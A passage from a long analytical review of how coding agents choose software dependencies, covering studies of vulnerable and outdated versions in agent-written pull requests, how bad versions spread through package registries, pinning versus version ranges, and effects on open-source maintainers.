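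Endor Labs has a commercial interest in high numbers. In the podcast, Plate called vulnerable open-source components the company's "basic bread and butter business". The company also offers an MCP server that checks the versions agents propose for the two faults the report counts, nonexistent versions and known vulnerabilities.

That doesn't make the figures wrong, and PinTrace found similar rates of vulnerable versions in answers from models without tools. But in the same episode Amod Gupta, who runs product and design at Endor Labs, said that at least 90% of vulnerabilities in open-source packages are in code that the application never uses. This claim also supports a product, since Endor Labs sells software that finds the vulnerabilities in code that the application does use. If Gupta is right, most of the vulnerable versions in the report would not have exposed the projects that used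 them.

### Copying from the existing project

An agent can also pick up habits from a project's existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this for insecure code, not for packages, by giving agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in whether similar code nearby was secure.

In 96 tasks that asked for a new web application, insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbours. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

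Nobody has run the same experiment with old pins in a manifest, but two comparisons in the CHAINS pilot are suggestive. Claude Code wrote version 2.32.3 of the requests library in a new project and the older 2.31.0 in a project that already had a manifest. For httpx, another library for web requests, it wrote a range that allowed the latest release in the new project, but pinned the outdated 0.27.2 in the existing one. Two comparisons are far too few to establish a pattern. A proper test would need many packages, and projects that differ only in the age of their existing pins.

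## Dependency changes in agent-written pull requests

Researchers chose the tasks in all of these experiments. Public pull requests on GitHub show how agents have changed the dependencies of real projects, and researchers can compare them with pull requests that people opened in such projects. Nearly all of this research uses one dataset.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories by 1 August 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because only this subset includes the changed files, comments and reviews. It covers 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

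*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports 21,799 pull requests from Codex (65% of the subset), 4,970 from Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025), so about two-thirds of the subset comes from eleven weeks in the middle of that year.

The comparison group is 6,618 human pull requests from January to June 2025, some of which may not be purely human work. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, but the other three agents' work appears under the user's name. An agent's pull request with no trace of the agent could therefore be counted as human. Some of the developers also presumably used AI to write parts of their code. Both would make agents and people look more alike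 than they are.

### The Purdue study

Singla and colleagues at Purdue University used this subset for the main study of agents' dependency choices, *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, released in January 2026. A second version, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, also proposes a benchmark.

The researchers read the manifest changes in every agent and human pull request, across seven package ecosystems, and found 117,062 dependency changes. Agents made 53,277 of them, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% version updates. People made the other 63,785, of which 15.8% were updates. The researchers then looked up each added or updated version in the ecosyste.ms vulnerability database and counted it as vulnerable only if an advisory was already public when the pull request appeared.

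Agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies and chose a vulnerable version 924 times (2.46%). People did so 659 times in 40,110 (1.64%). At the human rate, the agents would have made about

$$37{,}574 \times \frac{659}{40{,}110} \approx 617$$

vulnerable choices, so they made about 307 more than that, or half as many again. A patched release already existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31% of the human ones. Because all the advisories were public, an automated check of the pull request could in principle have flagged every one.

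The researchers also recorded how large an upgrade a project would need to reach a patched release. The last two columns here show their counts as rates.

| Upgrade needed | Agents | People | Agents, per 1,000 choices | People, per 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 188 (20.3%) | 266 (40.4%) | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Minor | 351 (38.0%) | 283 (43.0%) | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Major | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) | 9.0 | 2.1 |
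| Other | 45 (4.9%) | 25 (3.8%) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All | 924 | 659 | 24.6 | 16.4 |

Most of the gap between agents and people is in the row for major upgrades. Agents made 340 choices that needed a major upgrade, compared with about 80 expected at the human rate. The extra 260 are 85% of the total excess of 307. In the other three rows combined, the rates are close (15.5 per 1,000 for agents and 14.3 for people). Agents were slightly better than people at avoiding versions only a patch release behind a fix.

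This pattern would appear if agents sometimes wrote version numbers from memory, since those are often a major release or more behind. It would also appear if agents worked more often on older projects, where the rest of the code requires an old major version. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

A major upgrade can require changes to code or tests. *Update from Hell* builds its tasks from pull requests that a bot opened to upgrade a dependency and that people then had to extend with such changes. In one of them, Dependabot raised the glob package from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3, crossing two major versions.

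The table assigns a patch, minor or major upgrade to 879 of the agents' choices, but based on the 86.58% figure, only 800 had a patched release when the pull request appeared. Some of the upgrades are probably to fixes released later.

Agents and people introduced critical flaws at almost the same rate, 7.7 and 7.6 per 1,000 choices (290 and 305 flaws). Critical flaws make up a larger share of the flaws people introduced, 23.3% against 12.0% for agents, because people introduced fewer flaws of other severities. Agents introduced 629 high-severity flaws and people introduced 284.

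### Net effect

Singla and colleagues also counted the changes that removed a vulnerable version by upgrading or dropping the package. Agents fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, a net increase of 98. People fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net decrease of 1,316.

These two net figures make agents look much worse than the choice rates do, mainly because people fixed many more vulnerable dependencies. The figures differ by 1,414, of which agents' 265 additional vulnerable choices account for 19% and people's 1,149 additional fixes account for the rest. Agents had plenty of opportunities to make fixes, since they made roughly 29,300 updates and removals, compared with roughly 33,800 for people. But 2.82% of the agents' changes fixed a vulnerable dependency, compared with 5.85% of people's.

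Whether this reflects badly on agents depends on what their users asked for, because a pull request that patches a vulnerable library is meant to improve the net figure.

### Are agents and people comparable?

AIDev labels each agent pull request with a type of task. By the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 43% add features, 24% fix bugs and 12% change documentation. Routine maintenance, build changes and automation together make up 6%, and most dependency upgrades would belong in these categories. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,293 of the 33,596 pull requests (3.85%) were related to security, by a definition that includes security updates of dependencies. Most of that work was supportive, such as tests, documentation and error handling.

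So agents rarely had the job of fixing vulnerable versions. Singla and colleagues do not break down either group by task, and say they don't know whether agents and people worked on the same tasks. A fair comparison would compare agents and people on the same kind of work, either features or maintenance. This might remove most of the gap in net effect. It would probably narrow the gap in vulnerable choices less, because people also add new packages when they build features, but how much less is a guess.

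The human group is also small. Its 6,618 pull requests contain 63,785 dependency changes, or 9.6 each, compared with 1.6 for agents. Since most pull requests presumably change no dependencies, some of the human ones must change dozens or hundreds. If all the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.82-point gap would be about 0.6 to 1.0, and the gap would be statistically significant. But copying 40 old versions from a template is closer to one decision than 40. If such batches cut the effective sample to about a seventeenth of its nominal size, the gap would no longer be significant. That would be a lot of clustering, but it is possible with edits this concentrated. Resampling whole pull requests or repositories would show whether the gap remains significant, but Singla and colleagues report no such test.

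Counting per pull request reverses the result. People introduced about one vulnerable version for every 10 pull requests, and agents one for every 36. People's pull requests changed far more dependencies, so this rate is a poor measure of how carefully either group chooses. Still, merging an agent pull request in mid-2025 carried less of this risk, on average, than merging a human one.

An update from one vulnerable version to a newer but still vulnerable one also seems to count as a vulnerable choice, since the researchers looked up only the new version. This could raise the agents' rate more than the human rate, because updates make up 36% of the agents' choices and 25% of the human ones.

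The dataset includes pull requests that maintainers rejected or ignored, so some of these dependency choices were never adopted. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, maintainers merged 72.5% of all agent pull requests but only 57.4% of those that added a dependency. Differences between languages explain part of that gap, which is smaller in Python alone (76.1% versus 65.5%). Many of the 924 vulnerable versions therefore probably never reached a project. Some of the vulnerable versions in human pull requests probably didn't either, but nobody has reported how many.

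Human review probably doesn't stop many of them, though. Only 39.7% of the agent pull requests in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* drew a review or comment from another account. Siddiq and colleagues found a median review time of about seven minutes for pull requests unrelated to security. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) reports that developers merged most of the agents' changes to build files with few edits.

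The results may not apply to less popular projects. The curated subset holds under 4% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, and the rest are in repositories with fewer stars. Those repositories probably include more projects that an agent set up from scratch and nobody else reviewed, so I expect their rates to be worse, but no study has tested this.

The other limit is that Codex was weeks old when it opened most of these pull requests. The published tables combine the five agents' results, so a bad result for one could hide good results for another. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested in autumn 2026 mostly let package managers fill in the version numbers.

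### How often agents add packages

The gap between agents and people matters less if agents rarely add dependencies. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests from the same subset, in TypeScript and JavaScript (treated as one language), Python, Go and C#. Almost 30% of the pull requests imported a library, but only 345 (1.3%) added a new one to a manifest.

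This is compatible with the Purdue finding that 45% of agents' dependency changes are additions, because the two percentages have different denominators. If 98 of 100 pull requests leave the manifest alone, one adds ten packages, and one updates or removes twelve, then 1% of the pull requests add a dependency and 45% of the dependency changes are additions. The real data are similar. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies in the 345 pull requests, an average of about six each. They attribute much of the variety among these packages to a few pull requests that set up entire projects.

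Different denominators don't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 dependency additions by agents, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. If only 1.3% of the 33,596 pull requests contained additions, those pull requests would have had to add an average of about 55 packages.

The count for TypeScript and JavaScript is the most likely weak point. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in just nine of 7,480 pull requests, although 38.1% of the pull requests imported an external library. Those nine added 95 packages, an average of more than ten each, which suggests that the program recognised new packages mainly in newly created package.json files and missed single lines added to existing ones. The researchers checked 100 changes per language by hand, but if only about one in a thousand adds a dependency, a random sample of 100 would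 probably contain no additions. Purdue's larger count could also be too high, for example if it includes a package once for every manifest that lists it in a large repository.

The 1.3% figure is best read as a minimum until someone reconciles the two counts. The figure is 2.8% for Python, where the program found far more additions, and 6.1% for C#.

The agents specified a version for 75.0% of the new dependencies. The share was 82.5% in Python, 46.9% in C#, and 100% in Go and TypeScript, whose manifests normally include a version for every package. Twist and Zhang call this strong "version hygiene" and contrast it with earlier research in which models mentioned versions in about 9% of library discussions, though they note that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

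Specifying a version helps make builds reproducible, but it can also bring an outdated release into a project. An agent that writes `requests==2.31.0` from memory scores well on this measure, while one that writes plain `requests` and gets the newest release scores badly. Twist and Zhang did not check how old the versions were, whether advisories covered them, or whether anyone still maintained the packages. The Purdue team did not check for abandonment either, so there is no field measurement of how often agents add abandoned packages.

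### Actions and container images

Agents also choose dependencies outside manifests. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 16,112 changes to files such as automation workflows, container definitions and shell scripts in 4,022 AIDev pull requests. They searched for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk. They found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests, and 82.3% of all the smells concerned the software supply chain.

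These are mostly unpinned dependencies. In their poster, Sakib and colleagues use this category for changeable tags on GitHub Actions and container images, and for global installations without a version. It includes lines such as `actions/checkout@v4`, which Sharma and colleagues counted as stale. The concern here is instead that an attacker who takes over the maintainers' account can point the tag `v4` at malicious code, which then reaches every project that uses the tag.

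Pull requests that touch these files make up 12% of the curated subset, and 38.9% of them had a smell. That is 4.7% of all 33,596 pull requests in the subset. One workflow file can also account for several of the 7,160 supply-chain smells, since it often uses several actions and each can count separately.

Two language models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, labelled the changes, and a smell counted if either model found it. On 376 changes that people had also labelled, about 91% of the smells the models reported were real, and the models found about 78% of the real ones. So the total is more likely too low than too high. Hardly any of the supply-chain smells were critical, since 99.6% of all critical smells were passwords and keys written into files.

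Sakib and colleagues did not count supply-chain smells in human pull requests, so their finding doesn't show that agents do worse than developers. Developers also commonly write `@v4`, because the instructions for many actions recommend it.

### Why PinTrace found so few safe upgrades

In the PinTrace study, 95% of the vulnerable versions that models named had no safe release in the same major series, so avoiding the vulnerabilities would require a major upgrade. The same was true of 36.8% of agents' vulnerable choices in the Purdue data, though the two studies asked different questions.

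Singla and colleagues looked for the first release that patched the flaws already public when the pull request appeared. Wang and colleagues looked for a release with no CVE at all, using every advisory up to February 2026. For example, version 2.1 of a library might have a flaw that was fixed in 2.2, and a year later somebody might discover another flaw that affects all 2.x releases and is fixed in 3.0. If an agent chose 2.1 before the second discovery, Singla's method would record a minor upgrade, while Wang's would record that the 2.x series has no safe release. Under Wang's method, fewer series count as safe the longer researchers wait to check.

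The samples also differ. PinTrace counts each of 1,289 distinct versions once, so a rare old release counts as much as the most popular one, whereas the Purdue figure counts each choice an agent made. PinTrace also covers only Python libraries with at least one advisory, while the Purdue data cover every package in seven ecosystems. This difference in coverage also helps explain why 33% to 46% of the library references in PinTrace were vulnerable under the inline prompt but only 2.46% of the agents' real choices were.

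The 95% looks too high even on its own terms. When Wang and colleagues later tested mitigations, they found a release without any CVE for 91.33% of the libraries. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of those safe releases belong to a different major series from the versions the models named. That may be true for Django, which starts a new major series every couple of years, but it can't be true for a library like requests, if it is one of the 91%, because its 2.31.0 and current 2.34.2 share a major version. The outdated release list that affected Django 6.0.1 would produce this error.

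The Purdue figure better reflects how much work a developer faces, but it is probably a little low. The first release that fixes the known flaws may contain others discovered later, which a careful developer would also want to avoid.

### DepDec-Bench

Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would give agents controlled tasks in place of whatever their users happened to ask for. Each task starts from a fixed snapshot of a repository. The agent submits a patch, and a program installs the dependencies, runs the tests and scores the dependency choices separately. There are four kinds of task:

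- **Reuse.** The project already has a suitable package and the agent should use it. In the example, the agent has to fix the parsing of dates, and it fails if it adds a new parsing library when dateutil is there.
- **Justified addition.** The project needs something it doesn't have, such as checking the signature on an incoming web request. The agent should add an approved cryptography library and not write its own.
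- **Unnecessary addition.** A new package would work, but the standard library or the project's own code is enough.
- **Safe version.** The agent has to change a version and should avoid those with advisories or on a list of banned releases.

Agents would do every task twice, once with the rules in the prompt and once without, to test whether they choose badly because they can't follow a rule or because they weren't given one. They would get credit for reusing a package only if evidence from the test run, such as import traces, showed that the program had loaded it. If an agent chose a vulnerable version, its score would also reflect the size of the upgrade needed to fix it.

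The team also plans to use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the repository already has a package, and to run agents with and without access to tools. The KTH experiment did not include the second comparison. But the plan compares agents with simple rules, such as always preferring an existing package, and not with human developers, so it would not add to the pull request evidence on whether agents do worse than people.

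DepDec-Bench is only a design so far. The paper's roadmap still includes building the tasks and running the first models, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

### More recent field studies

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) provides newer field data. It searched public GitHub events from January 2024 to March 2026 and identified AI-written commits by explicit signals in the commit data, such as the named author. Across 6,699 established repositories, it measured which code quality problems each commit introduced or fixed. It did not analyze manifests, so it has no data on dependency versions.

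The method would suit a repeat of the Purdue study because the researchers copied each repository's full history. They could check the versions in every AI-written manifest change that reached the project, which would avoid the problem of rejected pull requests. They could also see how long each vulnerable version stayed there and who replaced it. The newest dependency counts from agents' real work date from July 2025.

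## How far a bad dependency travels through an ecosystem

The pull request studies do not track dependencies beyond the manifest. A bad version in an application's manifest does not spread to other projects, but one in a published library reaches every project that installs the library. How long it stays in those projects depends on how they and the library declare their dependencies.

### When each project gets the fix

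In an invented example, every release of an npm package called acme-dates up to 1.4.2 has a security flaw, and its maintainers publish the fix as 1.4.3 on 1 March. Two published libraries depend on the package. The first, acme-calendar 3.0.0, declares the range `^1.4.2`. The second, acme-invoices 2.0.0, pins `1.4.2`, perhaps because an agent typed the number from memory. On 10 June the maintainers of acme-invoices publish 2.0.1, which declares 1.4.3.

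Five applications use these packages. A fresh install here means one that starts with no packages on the machine.

| The application declares | Lockfile | When it gets acme-dates 1.4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| `acme-dates` at `1.4.2` | None | When its developers change the pin |
| `acme-calendar` at `^3.0.0` | None | At its first fresh install after 1 March |
| `acme-calendar` at `^3.0.0` | From February | When somebody updates the lockfile |
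| `acme-invoices` at `^2.0.0` | None | At its first fresh install after 10 June |
| `acme-invoices` at `2.0.0` | None | After 10 June, when its developers change the pin |

The pin in acme-invoices delays its users' upgrade to the newer version of acme-dates by at least 101 days, however careful they are with their own manifests. They could force the upgrade sooner with npm's `overrides` setting, but only if they knew that acme-dates was among their packages.

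If the maintainers of acme-invoices have abandoned it, the June release never comes. And if the maintainers of acme-dates publish the fix only as version 2.0.0, the range `^1.4.2` excludes it, so users of acme-calendar also have to wait for somebody to edit a manifest.

### Delays in real registries

Researchers have measured how far vulnerable releases spread and how long fixes take to arrive, mostly in projects that people maintained before coding agents were common.

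The broadest count, now old, comes from an analysis of npm's 610,097 packages and the security reports published before November 2017, which Kaplan and Qian (2021) summarise in *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries*. The reports covered only 269 packages, but 133,602 packages depended directly on one of them, and 72,470 (12% of the registry) had at least one release that relied on a vulnerable version. That last figure counts old releases that maintainers had since replaced, as well as packages that never ran the flawed code. In another study that Kaplan and Qian cite, 73.3% of outdated clients did not use the vulnerable code.

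Most published packages don't pass their dependencies on, because no other package depends on them. In the comparison of seven registries that Mens and Decan review, fewer than 30% of packages had any dependents, and fewer than 17% of those accounted for more than 80% of all dependency relations. A bad pin in a typical new library therefore spreads about as little as one in an application, but the same pin in a heavily used package can reach thousands of projects.

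Fixes spread slowly. *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) reports that half of the npm packages it covers had a "time out of date" below 582 days, and that the longest across npm, PyPI and Cargo was 4,495 days. The paper concludes from this that most packages update quickly, although 582 days is about 19 months.

Java projects often publish packages whose dependencies are already out of date. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) examined packages that depend on Maven's 500 most popular libraries, using a May 2023 snapshot. It counted a pin as stale if a newer release with the same major version existed when the dependent package came out, which is narrower than the usual meaning because it ignores new major versions. Even so, 148,811 of 244,819 direct dependents (61%) had at least one stale pin, and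 the median stale pin was 370 days and seven versions behind. Among packages that used the libraries transitively, 83% had a stale version, with a median lag of 427 days.

Most of these old versions had no known vulnerabilities. Vikram and colleagues found that moving to the newer release would have removed known vulnerabilities in 9.9% of the distinct upgrades, added some in 2.9%, and made no difference in the rest.

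More recent industry data look similar. The headline figure in Help Net Security's *Your dependencies are 278 days out of date* comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* also reports that library versions published in 2025 had an average of 1.3 known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.9 for 2024 and 3.8 for 2023, though six flaws in Java's Spring libraries explain much of the 2023 figure.

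These lags give a rough human baseline for the PinTrace tests, in which the median version a model named from memory was 22 to 35 months old. A version from a model's memory seems to start out further behind than the typical dependency in a maintained project ever gets. The comparison is inexact because a version's age is not quite the same as its lag behind the latest release, and most of the human figures describe dependencies that had been in place for a while.

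GitHub Actions may be an exception, because people's workflows are mostly out of date too. A study that Mens and Decan review found that most workflows used outdated actions and were at least seven months behind.

### Fixes that never reach the old major version

A version range helps only if the maintainers publish the fix within it. Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, found 1,553 packages in npm, PyPI and Cargo where a flaw affected several major versions but only one of them got the fix. For example, the maintainers of the npm package dset fixed a flaw in 3.1.2 but not in versions 0, 1 or 2, so a project that declares `^2.0.0` will always install a vulnerable release. Mens and Decan describe a study of four registries that also found that maintainers rarely brought fixes back to older major versions, even widely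 used ones.

In the Purdue data, fixing the vulnerable versions that agents chose required a major-version upgrade almost three times as often as fixing those that people chose. Neither a caret range nor a refreshed lockfile would have brought in those fixes, so somebody has to change the manifest and perhaps the code.

### Pinning or floating

Version ranges ("floating" versions) let in mistakes and malware as well as fixes. In a study (cited by Mens and Decan) of 384 npm packages, 11.7% of dependency updates broke something. Security specialists often recommend pinning exact versions for this reason, and pinning has become more common on npm since about 2020.

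Rahman and colleagues compared the two approaches in practice. They reconstructed which versions each package's declarations would have fetched over time, then followed 16,094 dependencies of highly rated packages until they became outdated or vulnerable. A dependency counted as vulnerable only if a fixed release already existed. The table gives hazard ratios, the risk at any moment relative to that of a pinned dependency, so 0.5 means half the risk.

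| Declaration | Becoming outdated | Becoming vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Pin, `1.2.0` | 1 | 1 |
| Patch releases only, `~1.2.0` | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Minor and patch releases, `^1.2.0` | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Lower and upper limit, `>=1.2,<1.5` | 0.62 | 2.69 |
| Any later release, `>=1.2.0` | 0.01 | No cases |

The first column shows the expected pattern, since looser declarations go out of date less. The second column is surprising because a tilde range allows the pinned version and others, so it should not be 48% riskier than the pin. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the reason is missing fixes in old major versions, but missing fixes would make the tilde range only as risky as the pin.

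A likelier reason is that the ratios compare different kinds of packages. Caret ranges appear almost entirely in npm and Cargo, while ranges with two limits appear mostly in PyPI, and the statistical model includes only the type of declaration. Some of the differences between declarations may therefore be differences between registries. (The paper's conclusion also calls caret ranges the most likely to become vulnerable, which contradicts its own results.)

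Comparisons within one registry avoid this problem. In PyPI, pins were 29% of the declarations but accounted for 66% of the time that packages spent with a vulnerable dependency. In npm the figures were 30% and 38%.

When a dependency declaration shuts out a fix, the package's own maintainers almost always have to act. In the study, packages got rid of a vulnerable dependency 23,429 times, and in all but 51 cases this happened because their maintainers published a new release. The count leaves out fixes delivered by version ranges, because a package whose range admits the fix moves to it at once and never counts as vulnerable.

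*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) estimated the effect of pinning by simulation. The researchers copied the manifests of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories, and in each copy replaced every version range with a pin on its lowest version. They then used npm's own resolver to work out what the original and the pinned copy would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

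The average project had 2.70 vulnerable dependencies with pins and 2.13 without, and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies with pins and 5.96 without. Pinning also did almost nothing to keep out malicious updates. The average number of dependency links that would automatically accept a new release fell only from 432 to 428, because transitive dependencies far outnumber direct ones. The median GitHub project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies.

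In large projects, pinning even made this worse. Let $F$ be the number of links that accept new releases automatically and $n$ the number of packages in the project's dependency graph. According to the regression in *Pinning Is Futile*, pinning changes $\ln(F+1)$ by

$$-0.519 + 0.084 \ln n$$

Pinning direct dependencies reduces the number of open links in small projects, but increases it in projects with more than about 480 packages (He and colleagues give 498, presumably from unrounded coefficients). About 26% of the repositories were that large.

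The cause is how npm handles version conflicts. It tries to install one copy of a package that satisfies every declaration of it, and if it can't, it installs several. Suppose an application pins acme-dates at 1.4.2 and one of its libraries needs `^1.5.0`. npm then installs two copies, and each can bring in its own dependencies with their own version ranges. Python's and Java's package managers normally install only one version of each package, so this result may not apply to them.

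The simulation assumes that developers pin the oldest version their range allowed and don't update the pin by hand for a year. These assumptions make pinning look worse than it is for a team that uses Dependabot, but they resemble what happens if an agent writes an old version from memory and nobody updates it.

Both teams recommend version ranges in the manifest and, for applications, a lockfile. In He and colleagues' sample, 44% of the GitHub repositories had a lockfile.

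Whether a library pins its dependencies affects everyone downstream. He and colleagues also simulated what would happen if 100 well-placed npm packages pinned their dependencies and their maintainers reviewed every update and adopted the safe ones immediately. This cut the average spread of a malicious update by 30%, or by 76% if npm let packages pass on their whole set of pinned versions. A pin in a central package can thus help the ecosystem if somebody keeps it current, but an agent that writes the pin and then finishes its task doesn't do that upkeep.

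### What agents would add

These registry studies don't separate agents' choices from people's, so estimating the agents' contribution takes some modelling.

How far a bad dependency travels depends first on what share of dependency choices agents make. AIDev can't be used to measure that share, because its researchers decided how many human pull requests to include for comparison. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by the economist Miklós Koren and colleagues, cites an estimate that AI went from writing almost no Python functions to writing 29% of them within two years. Agents' share of dependency changes could be quite different, since most of their pull requests add no package.

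The Purdue rates at least limit the size of the effect. People chose a vulnerable version 1.64% of the time and agents 2.46%. If agents make a share $s$ of all dependency choices, the overall rate is

$$1.64\% + 0.82\% \times s$$

At a share of 30%, the rate would be 1.89%, and it could not exceed the agents' own rate. This estimate assumes that the mid-2025 rates still hold and that the gap comes from the agents rather than their tasks. It also leaves out repairs, which agents made less often than people in that data. Unless one of these assumptions is badly wrong, agents would make an existing problem noticeably worse but would not change its scale.

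The second way agents might contribute is by choosing the same versions as each other. In the PinTrace tests, models named the same release of the requests library in three-quarters of cases. People also cluster on the same versions. The stale pins of the 148,811 Maven packages correspond to 46,365 distinct upgrades, so many packages share the same old version. The idea that agents increase this clustering is conjecture.

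If agents lead many projects to choose the same version of a dependency, the average number of exposed projects need not rise. Suppose 1,000 projects choose among ten versions, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw. On average, 50 projects are exposed. If all 1,000 choose one of those versions, the average is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all of them are exposed at once, and otherwise none are. Attackers would gain because one working attack would fit every project, though defenders would also gain a little because one advisory and one tested upgrade would cover everyone.

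Download figures could test this. If agents lead many projects to install the same old releases, downloads of those releases should fall more slowly than downloads of old releases did before 2025. The data would be noisy, because build servers repeatedly reinstall the same packages, and one busy project can generate more downloads than thousands of small ones.

### Old versions in later training data

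Agents could also keep old versions in circulation by writing them into public code that developers later use to train new models. Each step in this loop is plausible, but the loop as a whole is conjecture.

Let $x$ be the share of version mentions in a model's training text that name some old release. Models write a share $a$ of the next generation's training text, and people write the rest. People name the old release with frequency $h$, and the model names it with frequency $m(x)$. The next model's training text then has the share

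$$x' = (1-a)\,h + a\,m(x)$$

Suppose that people have stopped using the old release ($h = 0$) and that a model names each version as often as it appears in the training text, so $m(x) = x$. If the old release starts at 80% and models write 30% of the new text, its share falls to 24% in one generation. If models write 90%, it falls only to 72%. In both cases the share keeps falling toward zero in later generations, so the loop delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

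The result is different if a model always writes the most common version. Then $m(x) = 1$ whenever $x$ is above one half, and $x' = a$. If models write more than half of the new text, the old release stays the most common indefinitely, even though no person uses it any more.

Real models are somewhere between these cases. The arithmetic leaves out that developers train new models on old text as well as new, which slows any change. It also leaves out that agents running `uv add` or `npm install` put current versions into public code, which would help later models learn newer ones. The loop is most likely to develop in GitHub Actions workflows, where the agents in the KTH experiment looked nothing up.

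Such a loop could explain why so many of the versions in the PinTrace tests date from 2023, but so could people writing less about newer releases. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by counting version mentions separately in human-written and AI-written code from the same months.

### Whether agents weaken maintainers' incentives

Agents could do more damage by driving maintainers away than by choosing old versions. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* presents an economic model of how this might happen. In vibe coding, an agent selects and assembles packages, often without the user reading their documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise dealing with the maintainers.

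In the model, a developer pays to build a package, finds out how good it is, and publishes it if the reward covers the cost of sharing. The reward is the number of users multiplied by $\pi$, the reward per user, which includes anything users' attention brings in, such as sales of paid products, reputation or job offers. A share $v$ of users reach the package through an agent, and the rest reach it directly.

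Agents have two effects. They make software cheaper to build, because packages are ingredients of other packages. They also cut the reward, because the main version of the model assumes that people who use an agent bring the maintainer nothing:

$$\pi = \bar{\pi}\,(1 - v)$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the reward per user without agents. The number of published packages is proportional to $\pi$, so it falls by 70% if 70% of use goes through agents. With the paper's preferred parameter values, average quality falls by about 5% and users' overall benefit by about 36%, even after counting the gains from using agents. Development costs also fall by about 12% at that level of use, but that would offset only an 11% drop in the reward per user.

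The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about rewards, so Koren and colleagues also calculate what would keep as many developers entering as before. At 70% agent use, at least 84% of maintainers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as company salaries and grants, or users with agents would have to bring in at least 84% as much in rewards as direct users do.

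The dispute about the paper is mostly about that share. Whitacre (2026), who worked at the software company Sentry when writing *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, objects that economists treat open source as a business model, while developers know that it isn't one and fund it accordingly. If most maintainers are like those Whitacre has in mind, agents take away much less of their reward than the model assumes. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time, but they judge that such funding falls well short of 84% in many ecosystems.

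Whitacre accepts that the problem is real for projects that do depend on attention. The best-known case is Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, whose company sells products to people who read its documentation. Hackaday also considers the worry justified but says the size of the effect is unclear. It expects JavaScript, Python and web projects to be affected first.

Other assumptions are rough too. The figure for how easily users swap one package for another comes from a study of video games and consoles. The model also treats packages as alike except in quality, although Koren and colleagues point out that infrastructure packages have many dependents and little visibility. Maintainers of those packages never earned much from readers of their documentation, so they have less to lose, but the effects of abandoning those packages would spread furthest.

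There is some second-hand evidence for the central mechanism. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a press article quoted on the discussion site Tildes, reports that Koren's group ran experiments with six coding models and found that the packages they recommended often had large increases in downloads, without the engagement that normally sustains maintainers. The January 2026 version of the paper doesn't include these experiments. The finding fits the paper's model, but coding models also tend to recommend packages that are already popular, so the recommendations may not have caused the increases.

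Even if the model is right, it predicts fewer new packages and doesn't directly predict more abandoned ones. In the model, developers build a package once and decide once whether to publish it, with no later choice about whether to keep maintaining it. It is reasonable to guess that maintainers who earn less will also leave sooner, but the model doesn't include this.

Agents may also wear maintainers out by giving them more work. InfoQ (2026) discusses the paper alongside maintainers' reactions to the many low-quality AI-generated contributions they receive, a problem the analyst Kate Holterhoff calls "AI Slopageddon". Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated junk. Volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that didn't exist, which left them less time for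 real ones.

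## Trials of prompts, retrieval and retraining

Models name old versions and invent packages because of what they learned in training, so researchers have tried giving them better information in the prompt and retraining them. These trials measured vulnerable versions and invented names, but not whether the remedies help models avoid abandoned packages.

### Asking for safe versions and supplying them

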